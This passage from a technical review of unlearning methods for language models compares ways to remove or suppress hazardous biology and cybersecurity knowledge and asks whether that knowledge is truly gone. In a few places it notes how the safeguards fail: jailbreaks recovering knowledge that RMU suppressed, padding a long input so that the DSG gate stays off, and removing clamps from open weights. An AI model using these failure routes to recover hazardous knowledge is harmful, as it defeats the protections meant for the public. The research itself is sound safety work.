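The tube is hidden from every linear classifier across all patients only if this difference is zero. That requires either p₁ = p₀, meaning the tube and the diagnosis are unrelated, or m₁ = m₀, which leaves no linear signal for the diagnosis. Since the tube and the diagnosis are related, an editor has to give up hiding the tube among all patients, hiding it among patients with the same diagnosis, or keeping the linear signal for the diagnosis.

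In the experiment, LEACE made the images less useful for diagnosis and still left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues recovered most of the lost usefulness by dropping the first requirement. Their version lets someone use the diagnosis to guess whether a patient has a tube, but tries to keep the representation from revealing anything more about it.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a different requirement to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, erases one concept across all the data while exactly preserving the covariance of the activations with a second concept. This is possible only if the two covariance directions do not lie on the same line, much as A and B must not in the geometric example.

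One experiment compared how well LEACE and SPLICE could remove gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0 before removal, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. Both methods reduced the influence of stereotypes by about the same amount. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLICE increased the effect of factual gender from 15.7 to 24.3, so it changed the model's behaviour even though it preserved the covariance.

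These edits were in the last layer. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers and can distort the activations, which limits its use for removing factual knowledge that later layers still have to process.

### Silencing an output instead

When removing one feature would damage another, an editor can still stop the model from showing the first. Samanta and colleagues compared the two approaches in a network small enough to trace every contribution. The network receives 16 features, each present 10 percent of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses them into four numbers, and a separate readout for each feature estimates its strength. Each readout takes a weighted sum of the four numbers, adds a constant, the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero.

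The researchers fixed the encoder so that A and B point in exactly opposite directions. The network can still distinguish them most of the time, because A's readout responds to one end of the shared line and B's to the other. It fails when both are present because they cancel. For example, if A has strength 0.6 and B has strength 0.3, together they contribute the same as A alone at 0.3. This is a minor problem when the features are independent, because both are present on only 1 percent of inputs.

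The next table compares several ways to remove B from 30 such networks. The detection score is the AUROC of B's output, so 0.5 is chance.

| Edit | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Scale B's output to 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Train B's output to stay low | 0.504 | 0.020 |

Removing the shared line eliminated B but more than doubled the error on A. Training B's readout to stay low made B just as hard to detect from the output, and it could not damage A because the encoder was fixed and A's readout had its own weights.

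The factor 1/17 comes from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction of all 16 features and adds a penalty for any output from B. If B's true strength is t and its output is y, the terms that involve B are

(y − t)² / 16 + y²

The objective is smallest when y = t/17, so no change to the readout can satisfy it better than shrinking an optimal readout to one seventeenth of its size. But multiplying every output by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so detection stays exactly the same. An unlearning objective can therefore reach its minimum while all of the detectable information is still in the output.

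Training usually pushed B's output to zero, partly by making its bias more negative. Suppose B's weighted sum is 0.4 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.6, both outputs are zero. Raising the bias to −0.2 gives outputs of 0.2 and 0, which again distinguish B's presence from its absence.

Samanta and colleagues tested this in 100 networks by restoring only B's old bias. Average detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the restored output identified 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B. The recovery was useful but incomplete, and it required a copy of the old bias, which an outsider might not have.

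A second repair shows that a stronger output does not prove recovery. The researchers removed the minus sign from B's score whenever it was negative, instead of restoring the bias. The output rose, but detection fell to 0.159, far below chance. The most negative scores came from inputs that contained A but not B, so this repair made the network report B when it was absent.

Repairing the bias worked less well in other networks. The repair raised detection from 0.509 to only 0.538 when the researchers added a trainable layer between the encoder and the readout, and from 0.540 to 0.658 when the encoder had learned its own directions before they suppressed B. When they replaced the function that cuts off negative values with a smooth one, B's outputs became about twenty times smaller, but detection remained at 0.851 without any repair.

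Opposite directions can also develop during ordinary training. They appeared in 13 of 240 networks when features A and B occurred independently and in 116 of 240 when the two never occurred together. The researchers also changed how often each feature appeared, so keeping the two apart does not account for all of the increase.

### Training the encoder as well

Removing B's direction harmed A, while silencing B's readout did not. These experiments suggest that when two pieces of knowledge conflict, hiding one does less harm to the other than removing it does. Training that measures only outputs doesn't reward removal over hiding. Knowledge can also be hidden without a conflict. When A and B started at right angles, restoring the bias raised detection to 0.811, almost as high as when they started out opposite.

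The advantage of hiding B also depended on keeping the encoder fixed. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder change at the same rate as the readouts, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The average error on the other 15 features fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152, so weakening B inside the network did not require making the others less accurate on average. Much of that improvement came from training the encoder, since the error fell to 0.0165 even without a penalty on B.

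Training on the other features caused most of B's weakening. The researchers took networks with a silenced B and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025 when B still appeared in the inputs, but it stayed at 0.2 when they set B to zero in every input. Training only B's output reduced it only to 0.176.

This happens because B was independent of the other features, so it added noise to their readouts. If the readouts stay fixed and respond linearly to B, this noise adds an error proportional to the square of B's length, so shortening B improves every readout it disturbs.

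Some information about B still remained after the encoder had changed. A linear classifier trained on the four internal numbers could hardly detect B, scoring 0.511, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before the edit. Adding a small amount of noise to the internal numbers lowered the flexible classifier's score to 0.502, so the remaining information was easily disrupted.

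A network with 16 inputs can show that hiding knowledge is sometimes easier than removing it, but not how often this is true of language models. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in large models works the same way. In a transformer, most weights serve many outputs, so silencing one answer will probably affect others. Related facts are also not independent. For example, knowledge about a dangerous virus helps a model predict text about harmless ones, so training on ordinary biology could strengthen the signal that an editor is trying to remove.

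## Intervening only on relevant inputs, and writing the change into the weights

Clamping a feature can degrade the model's output on harmless text that also activates the feature. Gating is meant to limit this damage by first checking whether an input is about the forget topic and editing the activations only if it is. The effect of a clamp also lasts only while the clamp is applied, so a lasting change has to be made in the weights.

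### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Muhamed and colleagues developed a gated form of clamping called Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). They tested it on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 3. For biology, it works as follows:

1. For each feature, calculate the average squared activation on the forget set and divide it by the average on the retain set. Keep the 5 percent of features with the highest ratios, and from these select the 20 with the highest average on the forget set.
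2. For any text, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
3. Calculate this share for the retain texts, which come from Wikipedia, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. About 5 percent of the retain texts have a share above it.
4. When a new input arrives, calculate its share. If the share is above the threshold, set all 20 features to −500 on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

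The ratio in step 1 filters out features that respond to all kinds of text, and the ranking filters out topic-specific features that are rarely active.

Suppose a question has 12 tokens, and at least one selected feature is active on 5 of them, or about 42 percent. If the threshold is 30 percent, DSG sets all 20 features to −500 on all 12 tokens. Static clamping, the ungated method of Farrell and colleagues, would edit only those 5 tokens. If selected features were active on only 3 tokens (25 percent), DSG would change nothing, while static clamping would still edit those 3.

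When DSG does act, it makes a very large edit. If the 20 directions were at right angles, it would move each token's activation by at least 500 × √20, or about 2,236, compared with 25 for clamping a single feature from 5 to −20.

The next table compares the three methods on the questions that the unedited model always answered correctly (522 in biology and 275 in cybersecurity). The MMLU questions went through the same filter.

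| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU after biology edit | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU after cybersecurity edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| Static clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |

On both topics, DSG's accuracy came close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. More tuning doesn't explain its lead, since the researchers listed 48 possible combinations of settings for DSG and 280 for RMU.

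DSG does little damage in large part because of its gate. When Muhamed and colleagues used DSG's features without the gate, clamps stronger than −100 still removed the right answers but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99 percent.

However, these MMLU scores are an easy test for a gate. The biology experiment used history, geography, computer science and human aging, so the gate mostly had to distinguish virology from unrelated subjects. In the cybersecurity experiment, the researchers replaced computer science, the subject closest to cybersecurity, with biology.

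They also ran a harder test on MUSE, a benchmark in which the forget and retain sets are closely related. In one part, the model had to forget the Harry Potter books but retain information from a fan wiki about them. DSG lowered the knowledge score for the books from 33.90 to 1.79, while the score for the wiki rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. In the other part, both sets were BBC news articles from the same distribution. The forget score fell from 29.51 to 0.44, while the retain score fell only from 26.78 to 25.65. This result is impressive but harder to explain, because no general topic separates the two sets.

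A gate can also miss text it should catch. Muhamed and colleagues proved that, with the same features, DSG edits fewer harmless texts than static clamping and misses nothing that clamping would catch, but only if every forget-set text that activates a selected feature is above the threshold. A long input can break this condition. If 48 tokens of other text surround the 12-token question and activate none of the features, the share of tokens that activate a feature falls to 5/60, or about 8 percent, and the gate stays off.

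### Other ways to build a gate

Khoriaty and colleagues' refusal clamp is also conditional. It changes the refusal feature only where a health-related feature exceeds 0.05, but it has no threshold for the text as a whole.

Khoriaty and colleagues combined forgetting and MMLU accuracy into a single score. The refusal clamp (0.82), RMU (0.81) and the clamp on virus and disease features (0.80) scored almost the same. The researchers warn that this comparison may slightly favour their clamps on subjects close to biology, because they used harmless biology texts to choose their features but trained RMU with Wikipedia as its retain set.

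*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* bases its gate on a separate encoder with 22 million parameters rather than on the model's own features. The encoder compares each query with clusters of texts from the forget set. If the query is similar enough to a cluster, the method rotates the model's activations away from that cluster's direction without changing their length.

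Two control experiments on TOFU's fictitious authors separated the effects of the gate and the edit. The first applied a single direction to every input, which reduced the utility score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to zero, so the gate was essential for avoiding side effects. The second kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. Utility stayed the same, but the forgetting score was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for the rotation. That score depends on the probability the model assigns to the true answer, which an instruction to refuse hardly changes. The rotation does change that probability, but according to the paper, the forgotten content stays in the parameters.

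A gate can't work well unless it reliably recognises the topic. *ICCU* (2026) compared its own gate with a guardrail classifier on paraphrased and translated questions. Both recognised paraphrases well, but the classifier was much worse at recognising translations. ICCU's gate stayed reliable because it used an encoder trained on many languages. The test did not include DSG or the refusal clamp, but any gate whose features respond mainly to English text could have the same problem.

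### Recognising a topic without finding the knowledge

To remove knowledge that is spread across a model, an editor has to find every component that can supply the answer. A gated method only needs enough information to recognise the topic. When DSG acts, it disturbs every token at layer 3, and the 22 layers that follow compute from the result. It then matters much less whether the answer would have come from one component or from several, including backups.

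One experiment suggests that DSG's features don't need to be specific to hazardous knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of SAE features, for "Biology" and took the 20 most relevant results. They used no forget or retain texts and tried several thresholds. The best version outperformed RMU and static clamping. One would expect general biology features to be enough if the clamp works by disrupting answers about the whole subject.

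This is fortunate for DSG, because the theory behind its choice of features fits spread knowledge badly. The method ranks features by squared activation because, in a simplified model, the effect of zeroing a feature grows with f². The proof assumes that features are sparse or uncorrelated enough for their interactions to be negligible. But suppose feature j shifts the output by s_j. Zeroing several features then has an effect proportional to

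|Σ s_j|² = Σ |s_j|² + 2 Σ_{i<j} s_i · s_j

Assuming independence drops the last sum. If three features push the output in the same direction by 4, 3 and 2, their separate effects are 16, 9 and 4, totaling 29, but zeroing all three together has an effect of 9², or 81. DSG selects features that are active on the same topic, so they are likely to be active together, and the missing terms may well be large.

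Backup features cause a different error. An active feature can score highly even if zeroing it alone changes nothing because a backup takes over. A dormant backup gets the lowest possible score because its activation is zero, even though an editor would have to find it to remove the knowledge.

The proof also doesn't justify ranking features against each other. Muhamed and colleagues note that the output may be much more sensitive to one feature than to another with the same activation.

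These problems matter less for DSG because it clamps features to a negative value instead of zeroing them. In the same simplified model, clamping a feature with activation f to −500 has an effect proportional to (f + 500)². A feature with an activation of 5 has 100 times the squared activation of one with 0.5, but clamping it has only about 2 percent more effect. Squared activation therefore hardly predicts how much the clamp disturbs the model, and is more useful for finding features that reveal the topic.

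Gating is thus a reasonable way to restrict a model that people use only through a company's servers, but it offers little protection once somebody has the weights. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires closed weights, because anyone running the model themselves can remove the clamp.

### Training selected features to stay low

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to guide a change to the weights. It first ranks features by how many more tokens they are active on in the target texts than in the retain texts. It takes the top 10 to 50, depending on the model and topic, and keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as high on the target texts as on the retain texts.

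It then fine-tunes the model to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.01 L_unlearn + 0.99 L_retain + 0.01 L_coherence

The unlearning loss is the average activation of the selected features on the target texts, plus a term for the average activation of all features. The retention loss is the squared distance between the model's current and original activations on the retain texts. The coherence loss measures the same distance in the final layer, on 20 harmless sentences about the subject, such as an explanation of how vaccines work. Training therefore keeps the selected features low in hazardous text while preserving the model's activations in harmless text from the same field.

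CRISP uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to a weight matrix instead of retraining the whole matrix. The corrections are in early layers, between 3 and 9, but the losses also cover features in later layers. For biology in Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP selected features at every second layer from 4 to 28, so the early corrections have to keep those features' activations low throughout the model.

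Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and ELM. ELM fine-tunes the model to treat the target topic more like a harmless one. For each topic, they used half of the WMDP questions to choose the settings and the other half for the final test. They measured harmless knowledge with school and university questions in biology or computer science.

| Model and topic | WMDP accuracy with CRISP | Harmless questions with CRISP | Overall, unedited | Overall, ELM | Overall, RMU | Overall, CRISP |
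|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 68.29 → 30.93% | 76.81 → 74.13% | 56.60 | 33.93 | 52.51 | 60.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biology | 55.26 → 29.67% | 55.27 → 54.45% | 54.37 | 22.13 | 51.91 | 56.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | 40.95 → 29.38% | 54.00 → 53.00% | 61.32 | 58.91 | 52.47 | 61.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | 33.90 → 27.26% | 39.00 → 38.00% | 52.57 | 43.33 | 44.79 | 49.02 |

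In Llama, CRISP removed most of the above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology questions while lowering accuracy on harmless biology by less than 3 points. RMU left WMDP accuracy at 34.54 percent and lowered accuracy on harmless biology by 9 points. Harmless biology is a better test of selectivity than DSG's history and geography questions.

The overall scores for cybersecurity are less favorable. The unedited Gemma model scored 52.57, higher than with any of the three unlearning methods. In Llama, CRISP scored only 0.42 points above the unedited model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of five numbers: 100 minus WMDP accuracy, accuracy on harmless questions, MMLU accuracy, and two ratings of generated text. Gemma started only 9 points above chance on the cybersecurity questions, so unlearning could do little to raise its overall score, while any loss of quality would still lower it.

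Most of CRISP's loss in that case came from ratings by another language model, which scored the text from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it covered the intended concept. Gemma's fluency fell from 1.05 to 0.81 and its concept score from 1.46 to 1.28. Llama's fluency also fell after biology unlearning, from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU. CRISP therefore preserved answers to harmless multiple-choice questions better than it preserved the model's writing about the subject.

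The selected features weren't all as specific as their labels suggest. Neuronpedia labeled one target feature in Gemma as being about flowers and another as being about financial crises, but Ashuach and colleagues found that the first was also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisonings and terrorism. Suppressing such features only in hazardous text is safer than deleting them everywhere, but its safety depends on how well the retain texts cover the features' other uses.

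CRISP's change is permanent in that no one has to keep applying it, but this doesn't mean the information has been removed. The unlearning loss penalizes the activations of selected features in a fixed SAE, so it can miss information in the SAE's error or in other features. Training could lower this loss by moving some information into directions that the selected features don't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed representations.

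### Guiding weight changes with subspaces

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, modify RMU instead of training individual features to stay low. Their method, SSPU, ranks SAE features by squared activation on the forget set. It builds a "relevant" subspace from the directions of the highest-ranked features and an "irrelevant" one from those of the lowest-ranked. (A subspace contains every vector that one can make by adding multiples of the given directions.)

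SSPU takes RMU's random target vector from the irrelevant subspace and penalizes weight changes outside the relevant subspace. Its training objective is otherwise the same as RMU's. SSPU changes only MLP weights in layers 1 to 3.

| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
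| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |

SSPU's advantage in mathematics is more informative than its lower WMDP-Cyber score, because both methods brought the model close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and falling slightly below that level is not evidence of more forgetting. When Wang and colleagues disguised the questions as role-play, stories and other formats, accuracy stayed at or below 25 percent with SSPU but rose to between 33 and 42 percent with an ungated edit to one SAE feature.

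The paper describes the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to all the relevant directions, but the method doesn't ensure this. It finds perpendicular axes within each subspace separately, so SAE directions from the two groups can still overlap. A clean separation of topics may therefore explain less of SSPU's results than the method's name suggests.

### Editing the vectors that neurons write

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that edits weights directly, without fine-tuning. MLP neurons add vectors to the residual stream. PISCES uses an SAE to break these vectors into features, and changes the features that represent a target concept, such as Harry Potter or golf.

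PISCES finds the features by calculating which words each one makes more or less likely. It automatically searches all the layers for features whose words match the concept, and a person checks the results. PISCES then finds the neurons whose vectors contain these features most strongly, sets the features to negative values, and writes the rebuilt vectors back into the model. The edit has an effect whenever an edited neuron is active. Because the values are negative, the neuron then suppresses the concept, as a negative clamp does.

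The researchers tested 11 concepts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy on open-ended questions and MMLU as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

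PISCES was clearly more selective than RMU in Gemma, but the two were practically equal in Llama. They differed more after further training on related text that didn't contain the answers. With PISCES, accuracy on the target concept returned to 51.5 percent of its original level in Gemma and 65.4 percent in Llama, compared with 79.4 and 93.2 percent with RMU.

PISCES depends heavily on the SAE. It worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which had none. Using more features also tended to lower MMLU accuracy, probably because rebuilding each vector adds a small error. PISCES looks for a concept in many layers but in only one type of component. It leaves attention heads unchanged, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that these also store knowledge.

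### What each method changes, and when

The results don't support a single ranking of the methods. DSG and CRISP reduce Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to almost the same level, 29.64 and 29.67 percent. But the model started at 100 percent on the questions used to test DSG and at 55.26 percent on the mixed set used to test CRISP. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing these methods by where they make the change and what information they use to select it.

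| Method | What it changes | When the change takes effect | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static clamping | feature activations | on tokens where a selected feature is active | one |
| DSG | feature activations | on the whole input, if enough tokens activate selected features | one |
| Refusal clamp | activation of a refusal feature | where a health-related feature is active | one |
| Gated redirection | direction of the whole activation | if the query resembles the forget set | one |
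| CRISP | weights, through LoRA | on every input, with training to spare harmless text | weights in early layers, features at 6 to 13 layers |
| SSPU | MLP weights | on every input, with training to spare the retain set | weights in layers 1 to 3, features at layer 3 |
| PISCES | output vectors of MLP neurons | when an edited neuron is active | wherever it finds matching features |

Editing a single layer seems to work best early in the model. Wang and colleagues clamped cybersecurity features at six depths in Gemma, from layer 3 to layer 23. The edit at layer 3 lowered accuracy most, and deeper edits had progressively less effect. The gated redirection method also worked best in the first quarter of the model. An early edit affects most of the later computation, so these results don't show that the knowledge is in the early layers.

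CRISP's results don't show a consistent benefit from selecting features in more layers, although spread knowledge might seem to call for it. For each model, the search for the best settings included a shorter and a longer list of layers. The selected settings used the longer list only for biology in Llama and the shorter one in the other three cases.

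## Suppressed knowledge and removed knowledge

Whether a lasting edit such as CRISP's has removed knowledge or only suppressed it depends on what counts as removal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without referring to the model's output. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If the method removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

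I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, and U is the unlearning method, so U(θ) is the edited weights. The mutual information I(Y; U(θ)) measures how much information the edited weights contain about the answer. Knowledge is suppressed if the model has stopped giving the answer but I(Y; U(θ)) is still above zero.

The definition applies only to answers that nobody could infer from other knowledge, and I can't be calculated for a real language model. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, checking whether the model still gives the answer, whether it can do a related task that needs the same knowledge, whether a classifier can find the answer in its activations, how quickly it relearns the answer, and how closely it resembles a model that was never trained on the data.

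A low probability for the forgotten answer does not by itself show that the knowledge was removed. *Position* (2026) notes that even a retrained model may give that answer some probability.

### Trying the tests on models with a known history

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked several of these tests on models known to contain or lack a set of facts, the birth cities of invented people. The models were versions of GPT-2 small and a Qwen3 model with 596 million parameters. One version of each model learned all the facts, and another never saw the facts about 48 of the people. In a third version, Kaleem suppressed those 48 facts by training only the upper layers, so the lower layers' activations did not change and still carried the facts.

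The suppressed and never-taught models rarely gave the right city, and did so at about the same rate. The AUROC for telling them apart by their answers was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, even when Kaleem rephrased the questions.

Three other tests did separate the two models:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the city from an activation. Kaleem scored each person only with probes that had seen no prompts about that person, so the probes could not have learned the answer from their own training.
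- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there.
- The relearning test trains the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much it improves on the other half.

Kaleem then applied the tests to RMU and to negative preference optimization (NPO), a fine-tuning method that makes the answers to be forgotten less likely than they were in the original model. The table gives the AUROC against the never-taught Qwen3 model. A value above 0.5 means a higher score than that model's, and below 0.5 means a lower one.

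| Test | Facts suppressed on purpose | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 (both models) | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

RMU seems to have removed the facts completely according to the probe, but the relearning test suggests it hid them about as well as freezing the lower layers did. The case against NPO is weaker. With only 48 people, an AUROC of 0.6 is less than two standard errors from chance by a rough calculation, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so there is no measure of how much its result varies. But all three NPO versions of Qwen3 and both versions of GPT-2 gave results in the same direction.

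The last row shows that the unlearned models gave the right city far less probability than the never-taught model did. In GPT-2, the right city's average log-probability was −9.0 in the never-taught model and −33 and −36 in the two NPO models. Some of this drop was general damage, since NPO also made the cities less likely for people whom no model had learned about. But the drop was larger for the forgotten people, and a model never trained on them would not treat the two groups differently. The unusually low probability is therefore a trace of the training data. This test needs only the model's output probabilities, but it also needs a matching never-taught model, which developers of large models rarely have.

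How far an activation moves is a poor guide to what information it has lost. Kaleem also tested a rule that counts an edit as specific to the forget set if it moves forget-set activations at least 1.5 times as far as other activations. LEACE failed this test at every layer of GPT-2, although it had removed all the linear information about the cities. A suppressed Qwen3 model passed, although 27 of its 28 layers were unchanged.

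### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A probe reads activations, so it can miss a fact that is in the weights but doesn't appear in the activations for a particular prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that probes have low accuracy on models edited with RMU, yet jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) can still bring out the knowledge.

The probe may also be too simple. In the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, a linear classifier could hardly detect the suppressed feature, while one built from decision trees still detected it fairly well. Or the probe may be applied to the wrong part of the model. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) changed the activation of one token at one layer at a time. They warn that when such an edit has no effect, the signal may still be at other token positions or spread over several components.

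A successful probe is stronger evidence if it has controls like Kaleem's. It shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### Relearning needs a baseline

If a model relearns a fact in ten training steps, it is hard to say whether that is fast. Deeb and Roger note that there is usually no reliable baseline, and that training on the forgotten facts itself teaches them again. Some methods are also designed to slow fine-tuning, which could be mistaken for removal.

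To avoid reteaching the model the facts they test, researchers have used facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest. If the rest come back too, the model must still have contained them. When Llama 3 8B had learned the facts in its original training and unlearning had done little damage to its other knowledge, this retraining restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested, including RMU. A failed recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different attempt might succeed.

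Their results also suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the original training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune models on facts about invented people, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge.

A model can retain knowledge even when its outputs match those of a model that was never taught it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another of the same size on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost the same as the English-only model's. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

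They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, a process called distillation. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division.

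Distilling an already unlearned model into a new network also made the forgotten ability harder to recover, but training a new network takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues reduced the computation by partly overwriting the old weights with noise before distillation. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

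### One French feature in Gemma 3

A related task can reveal knowledge that a direct question does not. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, editing a single feature stopped Gemma 3 from producing French, but the model could still understand it, and its performance on MMLU remained intact. The researchers conclude that such interventions change a model's output without removing its knowledge. They suggest that the same may be true of edits to neurons, and possibly of fine-tuning.

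Under Deeb and Roger's definition, no edit to activations can remove knowledge, because such an edit leaves the weights unchanged. A more informative finding is that the model could still use its knowledge of French while the edit was active, even though the output had stopped.

Ablating a feature may not have such a shallow effect on a fact about a virus. A model may use partly different components to understand a language and to select it for output, and the French feature may mostly control that selection. Other experiments support this explanation. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one SAE feature at one layer switched a Gemma model's output to another language in up to 90 percent of cases while largely preserving the meaning.

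Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma 3 4B determines the language and content of its output at different layers. They chose passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activation of the prompt's last token from the good translation into the bad one, one layer at a time. At layers 15 and 16 of 34, this could switch the output to English, and an activation from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the copied signal concerned the language and not the content. From layer 17, the activation from the matching passage helped more than an unrelated one. In a reading test, copying the matching activation gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. An unrelated activation never did much better than guessing.

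However, editing a single SAE feature does not always change the output language. None of the features that Qian and Scherrer edited switched the output to English, even though copying the whole activation did. Their result may differ from the French one because they edited only the last token of the prompt.

Comprehension may also have survived because it depends on many features and the researchers ablated only one. *LangFIR* (2026) reports something similar for English. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the two features most specific to a language other than English made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but not in others. Ablating the two features most specific to English had almost no effect at most layers, possibly because information about English is spread over many features.

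Comprehension and production are also hard to measure separately. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to do so in several small language models but withdrew the measure because both scores depended on the probability of the same next token. A model that ranks the right word first must also prefer it to any single alternative, so on such a test a model can recognise a word without producing it but can't produce a word without recognising it. The problem is smaller when a model reads French and answers in English, because the two tasks then require different output words.

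The French result is therefore good evidence that one edit suppressed a language without removing it, but weak evidence about facts. A better test would ablate a feature for a fact, then ask the model for the fact directly and also give it a problem that requires the fact but has a different answer. If the model failed at both, the edit would have stopped it from using the fact as well as stating it, although the weights would still contain the fact.

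### Reading the knowledge in the weights

In a small enough network, researchers can look for the knowledge directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. The inputs are variables that can be true or false, and a formula consists of several clauses, such as

x₆ AND x₁₅ AND x₁₁ AND x₁₀

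The network should answer "yes" if at least one clause is true. After training, some neurons have clearly positive weights for exactly the variables in a clause, so one can read the clause off the weights. Other neurons suppress false alarms.

Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as a piece of knowledge and made the networks forget one or two of them. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target, then changes the original weights by the same amount as that training changed the copy's, but in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data that leaves out the target.

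The researchers chose settings that made the network miss every example of the target clause while still recognising the other clauses. They then fine-tuned it for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted the target clause as restored once the network recognised 80 percent of that clause's examples. The table gives the median number of epochs for clauses with no variables in common. The distance is 0 if the weights for a clause point in the same direction as before and 1 if they are at right angles to that direction.

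| Method | Distance from original weights | Trained on the target | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 epochs | not restored | not restored |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognised the clause, but the weights that encoded it had barely changed. A small change can suppress an output. Samanta and colleagues, for example, recovered much of a suppressed feature by restoring a single bias. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a similar effect in language models, where small changes near the output can distort test scores while leaving the underlying features intact.

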